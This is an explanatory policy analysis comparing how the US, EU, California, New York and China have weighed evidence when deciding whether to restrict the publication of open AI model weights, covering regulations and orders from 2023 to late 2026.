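In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report within 270 days on the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models' weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, published the report in July 2024. It covered what Biden's order called dual-use foundation models, meaning large models that could be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as hacking or helping novices make biological weapons.

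According to NTIA's *Conclusion*, the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency recommended leaving model weights unrestricted for now and monitoring the risks closely. It argued that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed to judge open models. That is true of evidence about how people use a model, but a developer can run a worst-case test without publishing anything.

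### NTIA's three steps, and how far they got

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. In the first step, the government would keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones, and give each an early warning sign, a threshold and some possible responses. It would also test closed models, because they show what open models will probably be able to do later. In the second step, officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and measure the open-closed lag, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway".

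Under NTIA's standard, the government would intervene only if the "marginal risks substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and a ban on publishing weights would need "significant evidence of risk". This is stricter than requiring a restriction to break even. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, a restriction that prevented 20% of the harm broke even if the harm had a 1% probability. If "substantially" means that the harm averted must be at least twice the benefits lost, the probability must be at least 2%. NTIA gave no figure for "substantially", so officials who agree on the evidence could still disagree about whether it justifies a restriction.

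The US government has carried out much of the first step. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the testing continued at the centre now called CAISI, which has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot. Its parent agency has also estimated the lag in hacking ability. The second step is mostly missing, at least in public. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but there seems to be no published threshold for deciding whether that is too dangerous. The US government has since acted against some models without using NTIA's procedure.

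### The export rule that exempted open models

In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also added an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this meant closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

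Under the rule, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models still outweighed their risks. It restricted closed models based on predictions of how hostile governments might use them, without waiting for an incident.

The rule took effect on 13 January, but most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on American companies and damage to relations with other countries. BIS didn't claim to have new evidence that exporting closed weights was safe.

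BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the rule. It submitted a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS rescinded the old rule on 19 November through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule removes the export-control entry for model weights. The rule's new restrictions apply to chips and rented computing power instead.

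### Lighter duties for open models in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has imposed duties on the developers of foundation models since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties because, according to the Act's preamble, open release already provides a lot of transparency about the model. The other two still apply because published weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

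An open-weight model qualifies only if its developer also publishes information about its architecture and use, and releases it under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models that people have to pay for and models licensed only for research or non-commercial use.

An open model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. A developer can contest the presumption but has to supply the arguments. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties don't amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

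The computing threshold can miss capable models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of data. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

R1's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold, so the model would probably keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it. NTIA warned about such thresholds in 2024, pointing out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model had enough parameters to meet the definition in Biden's order.

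The Act doesn't require evidence that a model has harmed anyone before these duties apply. The Commission can demand specific measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### California's two attempts

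SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, could have prevented some open releases. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

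The bill also covered the risk from modified copies, including those that other people had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Lawmakers amended its shutdown requirement to apply only to copies the developer controlled, so open developers would not have the impossible duty of shutting down everyone else's copies. They would still have had to consider what other people might do with the weights.

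Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, appealing to empirical evidence and objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He therefore rejected the bill's approach without deciding whether open models were safe.

A year later, after receiving the expert report he had commissioned, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release the model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to show that a model is safe enough to release.

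SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It counts letting others use, modify or copy a model as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as opening an API. The law doesn't treat information from a model as a catastrophic risk if people can find something similar from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore dismiss a danger because the information is available through web search, but not because an existing open model such as Kimi K3 provides it.

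New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, doesn't treat open models separately. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to the California law. Neither state has required a developer to keep its weights private.

### The US restricts closed models first

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. The administration's first hard limits on leading models came in June 2026 and applied to closed models. An order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and an agreement let the government approve OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6. The government hasn't published its letter to Anthropic, so outsiders can't check what evidence it relied on or what standard it applied.

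*贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, reports that the Commerce Department had revoked the Anthropic order by 6 July. Fable 5 was already available again, 19 days after the order. The interruption harmed customers, but a government can more easily justify acting on weak evidence when it can reverse the decision.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, so its decision was based on diplomacy rather than on how dangerous the models were.

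Listing a company mainly restricts what people may supply to it, such as chips or software. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing as a way to block American access to a developer's technology, but it isn't clear that listing would stop an American from downloading weights the company had already published.

Kimi K3's announcement in July increased the pressure for restrictions. Axios reported that the options included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House, citing national security, preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese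 open models, although OpenAI later signed the public letter defending open weights.

### Removing DeepSeek from government systems

The clearest action so far is a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), but DHS didn't publish it until October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter 26 June.

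One reason DHS gave was that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government broad access to companies' systems. DHS also said that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts, and that officials might type sensitive information into its apps. It warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, and cited research that found serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

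These are good reasons not to use DeepSeek's app for government work, but most of them don't apply to an agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, including some that may never send data to China. For those products, DHS needed evidence about the models themselves, and flaws in a phone app provide little. The studies by CrowdStrike and CAISI, which found insecure code and agents that were easy to hijack, would have been more relevant.

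The order was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude products for supply-chain risks without first showing that a product has harmed an agency. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence give no reasons.

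A low standard of evidence is easier to defend here than for a general ban, because private users are unaffected and agencies can buy something else. The restrictions still burden contractors. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many must check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek's products in government work and, if so, report it within three business days. But the secretary must review the civilian order every year, so it is less likely to stay in force through neglect.

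In November, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives went further. Their report, covered in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, made the non-binding recommendation to exclude all Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October that the US government had not yet added any developer of Chinese open models to the Entity List over distillation. As of early December, the government still seems not to have adopted any of the targeted bans reported in July. Americans not doing government work could still download Chinese models.

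### Misuse, copying and competition

The American dispute over Chinese models combines several complaints, and evidence for one doesn't support the others. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports, for example, that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is true, American companies have a serious grievance, but it concerns how the models were made, and a distilled model isn't necessarily more dangerous than one trained without distillation.

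Evidence of misuse is harder to find, though there is now more of it. In October CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is stronger evidence than forum discussions or simulated attacks because it involves real victims. The added risk from openness depends on whether the hackers ran the weights themselves or used DeepSeek's own service, and whether they could have done the same with another tool, but Ding and Anderson don't say.

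| Concern | Main public evidence | Does it depend on open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hacking tests and CrowdStrike's report of attacks in 14 countries | Partly, because users can remove the safeguards |
| Distillation | The September advisory from three US agencies | No, because a company can copy a model and keep the result closed |
| Espionage | DHS's account of DeepSeek's servers and Chinese law | Mostly not, because running the weights locally avoids sending data to China |
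| Hidden flaws | CrowdStrike's and CAISI's tests | Partly, because outsiders can inspect the weights but nobody can fix every copy |
| Competition | Low prices and wide use of Chinese models | Partly, because any company can host them |

A ban on American companies using a Chinese model would protect American developers from a cheaper rival and might reduce the rewards of distillation. It would do much less to prevent misuse, since a hacker abroad could ignore it.

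Competition is a legitimate subject for trade policy, but it is separate from the question NTIA asked, which was whether publishing weights creates more risk than benefit. The House report warns about security, but it also warns that the United States lacks open models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, which would be a concern even if every Chinese model were safe.

### China's draft controls

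China's proposal of 16 October 2026 went much further, as written. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 40 technologies in the draft, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology, including its weights, abroad if the model met any of the three conditions mentioned earlier (10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking).

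The draft would also ban the export of some technologies outright, including AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classifies as its "core data". These bans respond partly to misuse, but the three conditions for large models are based on scale and rank, not on how anyone has used the model. Kimi K3 would therefore qualify by size, while GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, would not.

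The draft restricts open models less than it first appears to. It exempts technology that is already public, and the Commerce Ministry says open-source technology may receive "automatic authorization". In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) reports that the ministry promises immediate clearance once a company files, but also cites the analyst Alex Colville, who finds it unclear what this would mean in practice.

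Under the Chinese draft, foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or API, but putting the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft therefore favors services that can run on servers in China over weights that leave the country. This is close to the opposite of the American order, which reflects DHS's concern about data flowing to servers in China.

One part, already in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before transferring any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says this includes licensing model weights for use abroad, and warns companies not to treat the draft's exemptions as already in effect. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release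 and overseas licensing by 22 October. That was only six days after the requirement took effect, so registration doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle for them.

The consultation ended on 15 November. Akin still described the list as a proposal five days later, and the government doesn't seem to have published a final version by early December. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it hasn't yet.

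Developers may have responded to that signal. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The timing fits that explanation, but Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already taken precautions with GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the government's draft rule appeared.

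### What each government accepted as enough

| Decision | Grounds | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Inconclusive evidence of added risk | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Predicted threats to national security, and computing used in training | None, because it exempted open models |
| EU AI Act | Computing, abilities or reach, as signs of systemic risk | Allowed, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
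| California's SB 53 | Computing and revenue, with an expert report on possible harms | Allowed, with a public report |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Unpublished | None, because the models were closed |
| US orders on DeepSeek, 2026 | Data security, Chinese law and software flaws, where reasons were given | None, because the orders cover only government use |
| China's draft, 2026 | Computing, size, rank, sensitive data and dangerous uses | A licence for exports, possibly automatic |

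None of these decisions seems to have relied on proof that someone had used open weights to do harm they could not have done without them. NTIA came closest to asking for such proof, though it would also have accepted strong evidence of future risk. The other governments mostly acted on signs of danger that were easier to measure, or on concerns about who controlled a model.

Jurisdictions set different thresholds for training compute. An open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would lose the EU's exemption, but SB 53 would not cover it, and it would need a Chinese export licence only if it met one of the draft's other conditions. The tenfold difference between thresholds suggests that they don't track danger closely. They are more useful for choosing which models to examine, as NTIA suggested, than for deciding which ones to restrict.

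The strength of some measures matches the evidence fairly well. California asks for reports, and the EU asks for tests and precautions that also produce evidence. The US government stopped using DeepSeek but didn't stop anyone else from using it. The order to Anthropic fits less well, because it led to a worldwide shutdown on grounds the public couldn't examine.

China's draft is the only measure in the table that could make developers get permission before sending new open weights abroad. If clearance is as automatic as the ministry promises, the rule will work more like a register than a ban. If officials start refusing licences, they won't first have to show that publishing the weights would cause harm.
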